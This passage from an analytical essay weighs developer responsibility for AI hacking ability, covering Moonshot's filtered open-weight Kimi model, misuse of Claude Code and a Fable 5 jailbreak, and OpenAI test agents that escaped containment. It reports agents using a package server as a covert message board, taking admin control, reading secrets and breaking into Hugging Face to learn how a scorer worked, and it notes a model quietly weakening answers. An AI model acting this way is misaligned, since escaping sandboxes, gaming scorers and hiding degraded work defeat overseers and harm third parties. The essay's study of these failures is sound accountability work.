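Working backwards gives a p of about 13% for K3, 54% for the unfiltered version and 43% for the released one. By this measure, the filter removed roughly 12 of the 42 points gained, somewhat more than a quarter. This is only a rough correction because real tasks vary in difficulty, but on either calculation the released version kept most of the new skill.

The figures suggest that once a developer has decided to build a much better coding agent, a filter like Moonshot's removes only a modest part of the hacking skill that comes with it. Moonshot still had a say in whether its model could hack, because it made that earlier decision too. It could also have filtered the broad training that produced K3, or kept the weights to itself, though these options would have required far greater sacrifices. The filter seems to have required little sacrifice, since the released model still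 came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench in Moonshot's own comparison.

The filter is only weak evidence of good faith, because Moonshot gave up points on a skill that most of its customers don't pay for. Moonshot also had reason to look cautious. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, notes that China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools only the week before. But a company can't filter and retrain a model of this size in a week, so Moonshot must have decided earlier, though it may have expected the rules. It also published a comparison it could have withheld, which shows that the "reduced" model still solves 81% of the tasks. A company interested only in appearances would more likely have announced the filtering and left out that figure.

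### After the weights are public

Moonshot published the weights on 4 November on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) mentions that Huawei had already arranged for the model to run on its chips. Moonshot can't monitor a downloaded copy for suspicious requests or cut off its users by closing their accounts, and anyone with suitable hardware can retrain the copy to stop refusing requests. Users hardly needed to retrain K3, because the government testers found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks.

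Filtering the training data suits open weights better than training the model to refuse. A model that refuses still has the skill, and a little retraining removes the refusals. If the model never learned the skill, an attacker has to teach it, which some could do. The *XekRung Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Security AGI Lab, outlines how to build a security model through further training on text, then on worked examples, then by reinforcement learning. But K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, and retraining a model that large is beyond most criminals, though not beyond a state. What Moonshot removed will therefore stay removed for many users, but it removed very little.

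Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer has to check a model before publishing them. Moonshot set the publication date when it announced the model, which left outsiders twelve days to test the hosted version. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its findings only after the weights were public. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach that level, though neither model completed the hardest range. Moonshot could have responded by restricting access if it had only hosted the model, but it had already published the weights.

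Under its publication rule, Moonshot aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports Moonshot's statement that K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months, and AISI's comparison with a model from June roughly supports this. The rule's weakness is that it compares a new open model with closed ones, which their developers can monitor and withdraw. Criminals gain most from models they can run unmonitored, so the better comparison is with other open models.

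The evidence on that comparison conflicts. In Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, ahead of the released K3.1 Pro and behind the unfiltered version. If this is right, the 9.5-point reduction mattered more than it seems to, because it kept Moonshot from giving attackers a better model than they could already download. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose results Franzen reports, scored K3.1 Pro at 64% on its Cyber Index and a version of V4.1-Flash at 57%. Moonshot can use the replaceability argument only if its own test is more reliable, and AISI's finding suggests that it isn't.

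If someone used the model in an attack, the attacker would bear most of the blame, and anyone who had stripped the refusals and passed the result around would bear some. Happe and colleagues would excuse a toolmaker who could neither foresee a harm nor prevent it. Moonshot could do both until 4 November and has had little power since, so it is fair to judge it by what it knew on that date. It would have a good excuse if someone in 2028 combined the model with an invention nobody has thought of yet, but a poor one if someone in 2027 used it to exploit a known Linux flaw on an unpatched server, because Moonshot's test measured almost exactly that.

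### What openness is worth

Even so, publication isn't wrong if the benefits are large enough. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. This addresses a real complaint about Anthropic's restricted programme. A hospital in Portugal can download K3.1 Pro without an American company's permission, and if it or a local contractor can run the model, it doesn't have to send its code abroad. AISI, which spends much of its time on the dangers, also counts private hosting, customisation for specific tasks, open collaboration and some kinds of safety research among the benefits.

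Moonshot also argues that such capabilities should spread gradually, which has some merit. If the most capable models stay with a few companies for years and then leak, everyone else faces the danger suddenly and unprepared. A steady series of open releases, each some months behind the closed models, at least gives people an idea of when to expect new capabilities. In July, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, and it thinks this has broadly held. K3.1 Pro became available to download just under seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's partners had roughly seven months before comparable skill was freely available.

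But defenders also have to install the repairs, which Ji and Lohn consider the harder part. An open model helps hospitals that have a competent security team but leaves those without one more exposed to attack. Whether publication was proportionate depends on how many there are of each and how quickly the second kind can get help. Neither Moonshot nor its critics have estimated this. Given that uncertainty, Moonshot should at least have left the publication date open until outside testers had finished. A delay of a month or two would have done defenders little harm, since they could already use the hosted model.

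### Training a model for defenders on purpose

OpenAI has made nearly the opposite choice, aiming for a dual-use skill that Moonshot tried to reduce and limiting who can use it. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI verifies the identity of security professionals and gives those it approves more permissive models. One of these is GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 deliberately tuned for defensive security work. The tuning makes the model refuse fewer legitimate requests and also makes it more capable, for instance at analysing compiled programs without their source code.

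Such vetting can fail, since a criminal may steal an approved user's account or be approved by mistake. Theft of a permissive model is also more dangerous, because some of its refusals are already gone. But OpenAI can close an account or withdraw the model when it learns of abuse, so a vetting mistake need not be permanent.

Suppose two companies have models that are equally good at writing exploits. One trained its model for the skill and offers it only to security teams it has checked. The other found that its model had acquired the skill by accident, measured it, and published the weights. The second company is more at fault, even though it didn't aim for the skill, because it put the skill within reach of many more attackers and, after its own tests, knew just as well what it was releasing. The accidental origin excuses a developer for being surprised during training, but not for what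 it does after reading the results.

Aiming for a dual-use skill can still count against a developer. The developer can't claim the skill was a surprise, and the training may add dangerous abilities that defenders don't need, as when a company trains for stealthy intrusion with no defensive use in mind. Otherwise, aiming for the skill is no worse than acquiring it as a by-product, and it may be better if the developer plans from the beginning who will get the model.

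Moonshot's experiment also blurs the distinction. Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same comparison of models trained with and without the security data. A developer that runs it learns which part of its model's hacking skill it could remove with little loss, so that part is no longer accidental if the developer then leaves the data in.

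## Misuse by outsiders: Claude Code in 2025 and Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic can cut off customers who misuse its models, which Moonshot can't do to people running Kimi's published weights. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that some of the customers misusing Claude Code were spies. In June 2026, it released Fable 5, which it considered too dangerous to sell without safeguards. Three days later, the US government forced the model off the market.

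### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers, who Anthropic believes were a Chinese state-sponsored group, used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude models write and run software. They broke into a handful of the targets. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the important steps.

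Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It disclosed the campaign two months after discovering it, and by then had improved its detection of such attacks. It did not say when the campaign had begun, so outsiders can't tell whether it took days or months to catch the spies.

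The company had good reason to expect misuse of this kind. In August, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) had described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, some in healthcare and the emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic wrote that it expected such attacks to become more common. After identifying the operation in June, it had built a new classifier (an automated screening tool) and a new detection method.

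Outside researchers doubted the November account more than the August one. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared them privately, but this didn't help anyone who hadn't received them. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that defenders could not check whether they too had been victims, and that government agencies had recently published such traces for other Chinese campaigns.

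Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said that nobody could tell which tasks the AI had accelerated. Klein said that people had done the hardest part, which was building the system around Claude. Claude also invented some of its findings, so the attackers had to check its work. Anthropic first reported that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, but a day after publication it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

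These doubts are about how much the AI contributed. Hardly anyone disputes that the attack took place. Anthropic had mixed incentives in describing it, since the story was embarrassing but also advertised a very capable product. Klein's estimate that the work would have taken a team of about ten without the AI is plausible, but it is based on records that only Anthropic has seen.

### Does another person's crime excuse the supplier?

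Anthropic didn't break into anyone's network. According to one common argument, it therefore isn't responsible for the break-ins, because the person who freely decides to commit a crime is responsible for it, rather than whoever supplied the means. A hardware shop isn't to blame when a customer uses its crowbar to break a neighbour's window. Without some such limit, nearly everyone who makes or sells anything would be to blame for many crimes.

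The spies do deserve most of the blame, but the argument works only if blaming them more means blaming the supplier less. Suppose a night watchman leaves a warehouse unlocked and burglars empty it. The burglars are fully to blame for the theft, but the watchman is still to blame for leaving the door unlocked. The burglars' free choice doesn't excuse him, because his job was to guard against burglary. Anthropic took on a similar job when it built safeguards against criminal use and offered them as a reason to trust its product.

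Foreseeing crime in general is not enough to put a supplier at fault, though. Every carmaker knows that bank robbers will use some of its cars, and nobody thinks it should stop making them. Fault depends on how specific the supplier's knowledge is and what it could reasonably do about it. If the customer buying the crowbar says which window he plans to use it on, the shop assistant shouldn't sell it to him. In August Anthropic knew the type of crime but not who would commit the next one, so its duty was to look for such people and make their work harder. Once it had identified particular accounts in September, it had to stop them, and Anthropic says it did.

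Some suppliers owe more care than others, as a comparison with weapons shows. A gun can do more damage than a crowbar and a dealer can check the buyer, so it is reasonable to expect more care from a gun dealer than from a hardware shop. A missile maker intends its product to destroy things, so it can only defend itself by arguing that its customers will use the missiles justifiably. Claude Code's purpose is much closer to the crowbar's, since most people use it for ordinary programming. But a crowbar's maker has no control over it after the sale, while Anthropic can record what its customers ask for, refuse a request or close an account halfway through a job.

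Unlike a crowbar, Claude also did much of the work. A better comparison might be a firm that rents out a workshop with skilled staff and security cameras. If a customer gets the staff to cut keys for stolen cars, the firm is not the thief, but the cars' owners may fairly ask what the cameras recorded and how long it took anyone to look. Anthropic has partly answered the first question, but to answer the second it would have to say when the campaign began.

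How much a supplier contributes also depends on who the criminal is. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American product when they could have used private models of their own. If they had that option, Claude mostly saved them labour. Anthropic's August report describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently couldn't have made it work without Claude. Anthropic contributed more to his crimes than to the state hackers' more serious ones.

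Anthropic argued that releasing such models was justified because they help defenders, and it later made the same argument for Mythos Preview. Its investigators also used Claude to analyse the campaign. This argument depends on the company catching misuse early enough.

### Fable 5 and its safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards on Mythos 5 and gave it only to selected defenders. On Fable 5, classifiers screen conversations for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one triggers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the classifiers would catch some harmless requests.

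Anthropic was less open about another restriction. According to a paragraph in its 319-page system card, Fable would weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash over this paragraph. Nobody had a similar complaint about the hacking safeguards; the problem there was that Amazon's researchers got past them.

### What the White House objected to

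Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and the company promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive then mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, and he did so that day.

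Accounts of the next day conflict. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, with no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before foreign nationals could use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

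The letter didn't specify the danger. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, gave a fuller version of the government's case the next day, based on conversations with people inside and outside government. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said the jailbreak got past the barrier between the consumer product and Mythos's hacking abilities. The administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks accused the company of putting its product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness".

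The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the export limits. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites an unnamed source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

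### How Anthropic answered and how it ended

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, called the finding narrow. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It argued that if such a finding justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear procedures.

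Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Fable had written code showing how to exploit one of them, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic had chosen to give her the report, but she and other security professionals then risked their reputations by signing an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls.

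Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in routine coding. The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that the Commerce Secretary reserved the right, in a letter, to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments.

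Anthropic has the better case on the technical question. The government has published no evidence that the jailbreak gave anyone abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked who did the analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But according to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

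The charge that Anthropic was overconfident is harder to dismiss. It had spent two months warning publicly how dangerous this class of model was, and when officials became alarmed, it argued with them about severity instead of pausing. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, thinks the company must take some responsibility for the overreaction. But Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times, according to a source close to the company, and says the government had helped to test the safeguards. A developer that switched off a widely used product whenever someone reported a minor jailbreak would never keep one running for long. Anthropic's reluctance was reasonable if officials did withhold the details, but if they explained the problem that morning, a short pause to check it would have been more careful.

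### What a developer should show before release

The case for selling Fable depends on its safeguards, because the model underneath is the one Anthropic won't sell to the public. Albergotti notes that every model has been jailbroken, so a developer in this position can't promise that nobody will get past the safeguards. It should have to show that the safeguards leave attackers little better off than they were before, and that it will notice and act when they fail.

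Test results are the obvious place to start, but they are easy to misread. With the classifiers on, Fable made no progress in Anthropic's hacking evaluations, though nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those runs. A more useful result comes from a bug bounty, in which outsiders earn money for finding weaknesses. In over 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Suppose that real attackers are as skilled as the bounty hunters and that both find such jailbreaks at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance P of finding none in 1,000 hours is then

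P = e^(−1000r)

This is still about 5% when r is 0.003, or one jailbreak in roughly 330 hours of work. So the bounty alone can't rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, that ten people working full-time would find one in about a week. Anthropic also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic was right to publish this and to describe its aim as making jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch, since the tests could not show that there were none.

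The developer should also say how much risk remains, measured against what attackers can already do. After the dispute, Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. This is the most defensible form of the replaceability argument, because it relies on models that already exist rather than ones a rival might build. A developer could still abuse it by comparing each model only with its own previous one, so that each release seems to add little risk even as the total grows. That objection doesn't apply to Anthropic here, because the comparison was with GPT-5.5 and Kimi, which other developers built.

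Monitoring has to catch what the safeguards miss, as it did in 2025. For Fable, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic says this hurt it with customers, which is believable and makes the policy decent evidence of good faith. But the records are useful only if someone looks at them in time. The most informative figure would be how long past attackers went unnoticed, and a developer that has caught some should be able to publish it.

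Finally, a developer must be able to withdraw a model and should say beforehand what would make it do so. Anthropic showed it could withdraw Fable by shutting it down within five hours of the letter. But Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for judging a jailbreak's severity, so they argued over it in a single day with a great deal of Anthropic's revenue at stake. The shutdown also cut off everyone's access to Mythos 5 that night, including that of defenders who had been using it to repair software. Developers therefore need an option short of a full shutdown, such as sending a much wider range of requests to the older model while they investigate. The classifier that ended the dispute did roughly this, but Anthropic started work on it only after the model was offline.

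## OpenAI and Hugging Face: a safety test that harmed another company

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of them left their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the website where Moonshot and many other developers publish models. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private collections of code. No outsider directed this break-in, so if anyone was seriously at fault, it was OpenAI. In the earlier case, the spies who misused Claude Code bore most of the blame for their break-ins.

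Hardly anyone thinks OpenAI intended the attack, so the dispute is about whether it was careful enough. Its staff had seen signs of trouble since May, and how they responded to each one is the best evidence of how careful the company was. Most of what outsiders know about those responses comes from OpenAI's own technical report, published on 26 August.

### Why the safeguards were off

OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit a given software vulnerability. The company had switched off the classifiers that stop customers from using its models for hacking, because a model that refuses the task gets a low score however capable it is. A misleadingly low score could lead the company to release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs, so developers normally switch off such classifiers in capability evaluations.

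But testing a model for dangerous abilities requires stronger containment than ordinary work, just as a laboratory that grows a dangerous virus to test a vaccine needs better locks than an ordinary clinic. Testers can't know beforehand how capable a model is, so the containment has to hold against a better hacker than they expect. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that, after the attack, safety experts concluded that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, the top level of concern.

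OpenAI could also have monitored the tests and still measured the model's full ability. It has automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, which doesn't lower the model's score. The company already used them on many training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using tools), but not on these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had been improving its monitors with what it learned from the attack, so an earlier version might have done worse. Even so, OpenAI could have spared the computing power for monitoring, which its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts at roughly 20% of the computing power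 being monitored.

The tasks encouraged cheating. Before the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and the benchmark's creators had suggested that some were impossible. OpenAI gave the tasks to a research model that it had trained to be persistent, and allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers can buy. During the attack, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI had studied for a decade how models find illegitimate ways to score well, so it could have expected cheating, though it is less obvious that it should have expected the cheating to involve another company's servers.

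### What staff saw in May

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a task that depended on online files, although it had no internet access. It tried to get online through an internal server that supplied software packages, and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on that server asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found the notes and added their own, and the server became a message board for agents that were supposed to work alone. By 26 May, some of them had used the server to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access.

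OpenAI hasn't said which team this was or whom it told. Halting a large training run would have been expensive, but OpenAI might have been able to close the route to the internet without halting the run. When OpenAI finally repaired the server in July, the work took about two days.

The first escape looks like an accident, since training produces a lot of strange behaviour and the agents had exploited a flaw in another company's software. What followed is harder to call an accident, because with the classifiers off, OpenAI was relying on the barrier between the agents and the internet, and a team had seen that agents could get through it. Leaving the barrier unfixed for over a month was negligent, even if nobody on the team imagined an attack on another company.

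A more specific warning came on the same day in May, when agents in an unrelated experiment used strangers' exposed credentials to post material on Hugging Face itself. OpenAI has found no connection between this incident and the July breach, and its report doesn't mention anyone noticing the posts at the time. If somebody did, OpenAI could have foreseen the likely victim as well as the kind of harm.

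### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. The staff who investigated traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before, though nothing OpenAI has published suggests that the staff knew this.

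OpenAI would have lost very little by stopping the test. It could have repeated the test later, and it never intended to release the research model that went on to drive the attack, so no product launch depended on that model's score.

Whether the decision was reckless depends on what the on-call staff were thinking, which OpenAI has not disclosed. They were reckless if they thought the agents might get out and took the risk anyway, and negligent if they saw agents behaving like hackers in a hacking test and assumed that this was what the test was for. They had little to lose by stopping, which makes the decision harder to excuse. But it also makes negligence the more probable explanation, because they had little reason to take the risk knowingly.

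### The restart of 7 July

By 5 July the agents' activity had overwhelmed the package server, and the outage triggered another alert. This time, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They evidently understood that the agents were involved, because they revoked the agents' credentials and restricted what agents could ask the server to do. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it, and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. On 7 July it restarted the hacking tests, and shortly after midnight the agents were on the internet again.

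OpenAI's defence is that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. This is awkward, because on-call responders had identified the board eight days before the compromise came to light. The defence is also incomplete, because anyone who had read the findings of 5 July knew, even without hearing of the board, that models under test had taken over one of the company's own servers.

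The repair was genuine, and the agents' first three attempts to get out through the rebuilt server failed. But fixing one flaw was unlikely to contain them for long. They had found a flaw that nobody knew existed, so OpenAI should have expected them to look for another. It could have cut the tests off from the package server altogether, as it did on 20 July, or had someone watch them closely.

This would have slowed research, and perhaps also the testing of GPT-5.6 Sol, another model involved in the attack, which OpenAI released that month. But the agents had got out only days before, so OpenAI had less reason to resist the delay than a company facing a remote risk. The restart comes closest to recklessness of all OpenAI's decisions. It was reckless if whoever approved it believed that the agents might well get out again, and seriously negligent if that person sincerely thought the repair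 had solved the problem.

### Breach, detection and disclosure

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI didn't know about the attack at the time, so it made no decision about it. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. This suggests that OpenAI really didn't know its agents were responsible, but also shows how little it could see of what they were doing.

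The alert that finally exposed the agents, on 19 July, was about their break-in to OpenAI's own systems, where they were able to read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies realized they were investigating the same attack. If the agents had not broken into OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to discover the attack on Hugging Face.

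Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quickly stopped the tests, informed Hugging Face and disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. OpenAI deserves credit for that speed, but it is only modest evidence of candour. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their records, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long.

### Does a company know what its employees know?

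Nobody at OpenAI seems to have had all the information. Suppose a deckhand on a ferry notices water in the hold, and an engineer notices that the pump never stops. The captain hears from neither of them, replaces a blown fuse and sets sail. Did the ferry company know that its ship was leaking?

A rule that a company knows whatever any of its employees knows would be too harsh. By that rule, OpenAI knew by 7 July that its agents could reach the internet, cooperate and take over a server through a previously unknown flaw. But a company with thousands of staff would also count as knowing every observation that any of them ever made, including those that nobody could have recognised as important. A rule that a company knows only what its leaders know would be worse, because it would reward leaders for arranging not to hear bad news.

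It is fairer to treat a company as knowing whatever would have reached the people with the power to act under a reasonable reporting system. Such a system should clearly cover a model in training gaining forbidden internet access, and agents moving through the company's network during a hacking test. OpenAI should therefore have known about the danger by late May, and certainly by late June. Its failure to pass on the warnings resembles one of Holly Smith's benighting acts, so the leaders' ignorance is at most a partial excuse.

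Knowledge divided among employees supports a charge of negligence better than one of recklessness, because recklessness requires at least one person to be aware of the risk. If the deckhand knows only about the water and the engineer only about the pump, neither is aware that the ferry might sink. A company's leaders can still be reckless about the reporting system itself if they know that it fails to pass warnings on and they don't fix it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's leaders knew of such a problem.

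Responders to the June alert had worked out what the agents were doing two weeks before the breach, so hindsight can't explain why that alert looks serious. OpenAI could object that a large research operation sees odd behaviour every day, and that these episodes stand out only because the breach is now known. That objection is stronger for the May sightings, which hindsight may make look clearer than they were.

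OpenAI implicitly admitted what was wrong by changing its rules. In June, staff apparently needed a reason to stop a suspicious test. Now, when the company's monitors raise a severe alert, the staff on duty should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also promises clearer rules on who must be told about a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

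### Motive

Hugging Face saw no sign of malice in the agents' conduct. Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped to write its technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The agent issued potentially destructive commands only as simulations. This is reassuring about the damage, but it is weak evidence about OpenAI's intent or care, because even a careless or malicious company can have a model that avoids breaking things.

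There is better evidence that OpenAI intended no harm. It had nothing to gain from attacking a business partner, and the attack led to a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, states that OpenAI didn't want its models to hack Hugging Face, though it criticises the company for weak containment. OpenAI has also shown that it will sometimes stop when it recognises a problem. It took another misaligned internal model offline until it had built new safeguards, and thezvi credits it for this in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*.

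OpenAI's announcement of its role attracted more suspicion. OpenAI (2026) titled it "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". In it, the company also praised the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited defenders to apply for access to them. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. He has a point about the tone, but trying to profit from the publicity after an accident doesn't show that a company wanted the accident, and OpenAI did disclose the essential fact that its models were responsible.

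The later admissions are more useful. In its technical report, OpenAI says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary it published the same day says "should have". Only the second wording admits fault. But the summary, which far more people will read, omits the 27 June alert from its timeline. It mentions what the internal team saw in May but not that on-call staff investigated the agents in June and let them continue. OpenAI disclosed this in the technical report, so it wasn't hiding it, but the omission makes the company look better in the summary than in the full record.

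### The outside review

OpenAI invited two independent groups to examine the agents' behaviour: METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only one specified vulnerability in each task, although the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be exploited that way. The company had therefore set many agents a task that they could complete only by cheating, though it hadn't asked for the attack, even by implication.

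The reviewers also corrected a detail in OpenAI's first account, which described the agents as stealing test answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained improperly, though the scorer in OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how answers were obtained.

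However, the review does little to show whether OpenAI took enough care. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the reviewers read date from 7 July or later. The events of May, the quality of the safeguards and OpenAI's plans to fix them were out of scope. The period includes the 27 June alert and the decision to restart, but the agreed questions were about the agents, not the staff. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and confirming its claims wasn't part of their task.

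The reviewers' independence was also limited. The team spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The reviewers say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside reviewers, and that this affected some drafting decisions, though they stand by their findings. The records were far too long for three people to read, so the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them.

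In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader thought such a method would fail catastrophically in a more serious case. Another pointed out that OpenAI had originally planned a two-day visit and twice invited the team back when its data proved inadequate. OpenAI also handed over more than a thousand unredacted records, even though they showed its models behaving worse than its first announcement had suggested. Both actions count in its favour. But it is easier to be open about the models than about the people who ran them, and outsiders still depend on OpenAI's own account of those people.

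### What OpenAI had not disclosed

OpenAI soon came under pressure to release details. Two days after the disclosure, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked OpenAI for its cooperation but demanded "radical transparency" and $100 million in computing power for cyber defence. OpenAI promised a technical report and delivered it five weeks after the first announcement, which is reasonably quick for an investigation of this size.

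The report is incomplete on the points where fault is hardest to judge. It doesn't explain what the team did with its May discovery, why the on-call staff saw no need to stop, or who approved the restart. Forlini also notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents, though the reviewers' description of the instructions partly makes up for this.

OpenAI was slower to report a similar incident on a German forum. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, the company kept quiet about it and argued that the AI industry had no clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour. That is a fair excuse for being unsure whether to report minor oddities in training, but a weak one when an agent has interfered with someone else's website. OpenAI said it would change its approach to reporting.

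### The pauses in August and September

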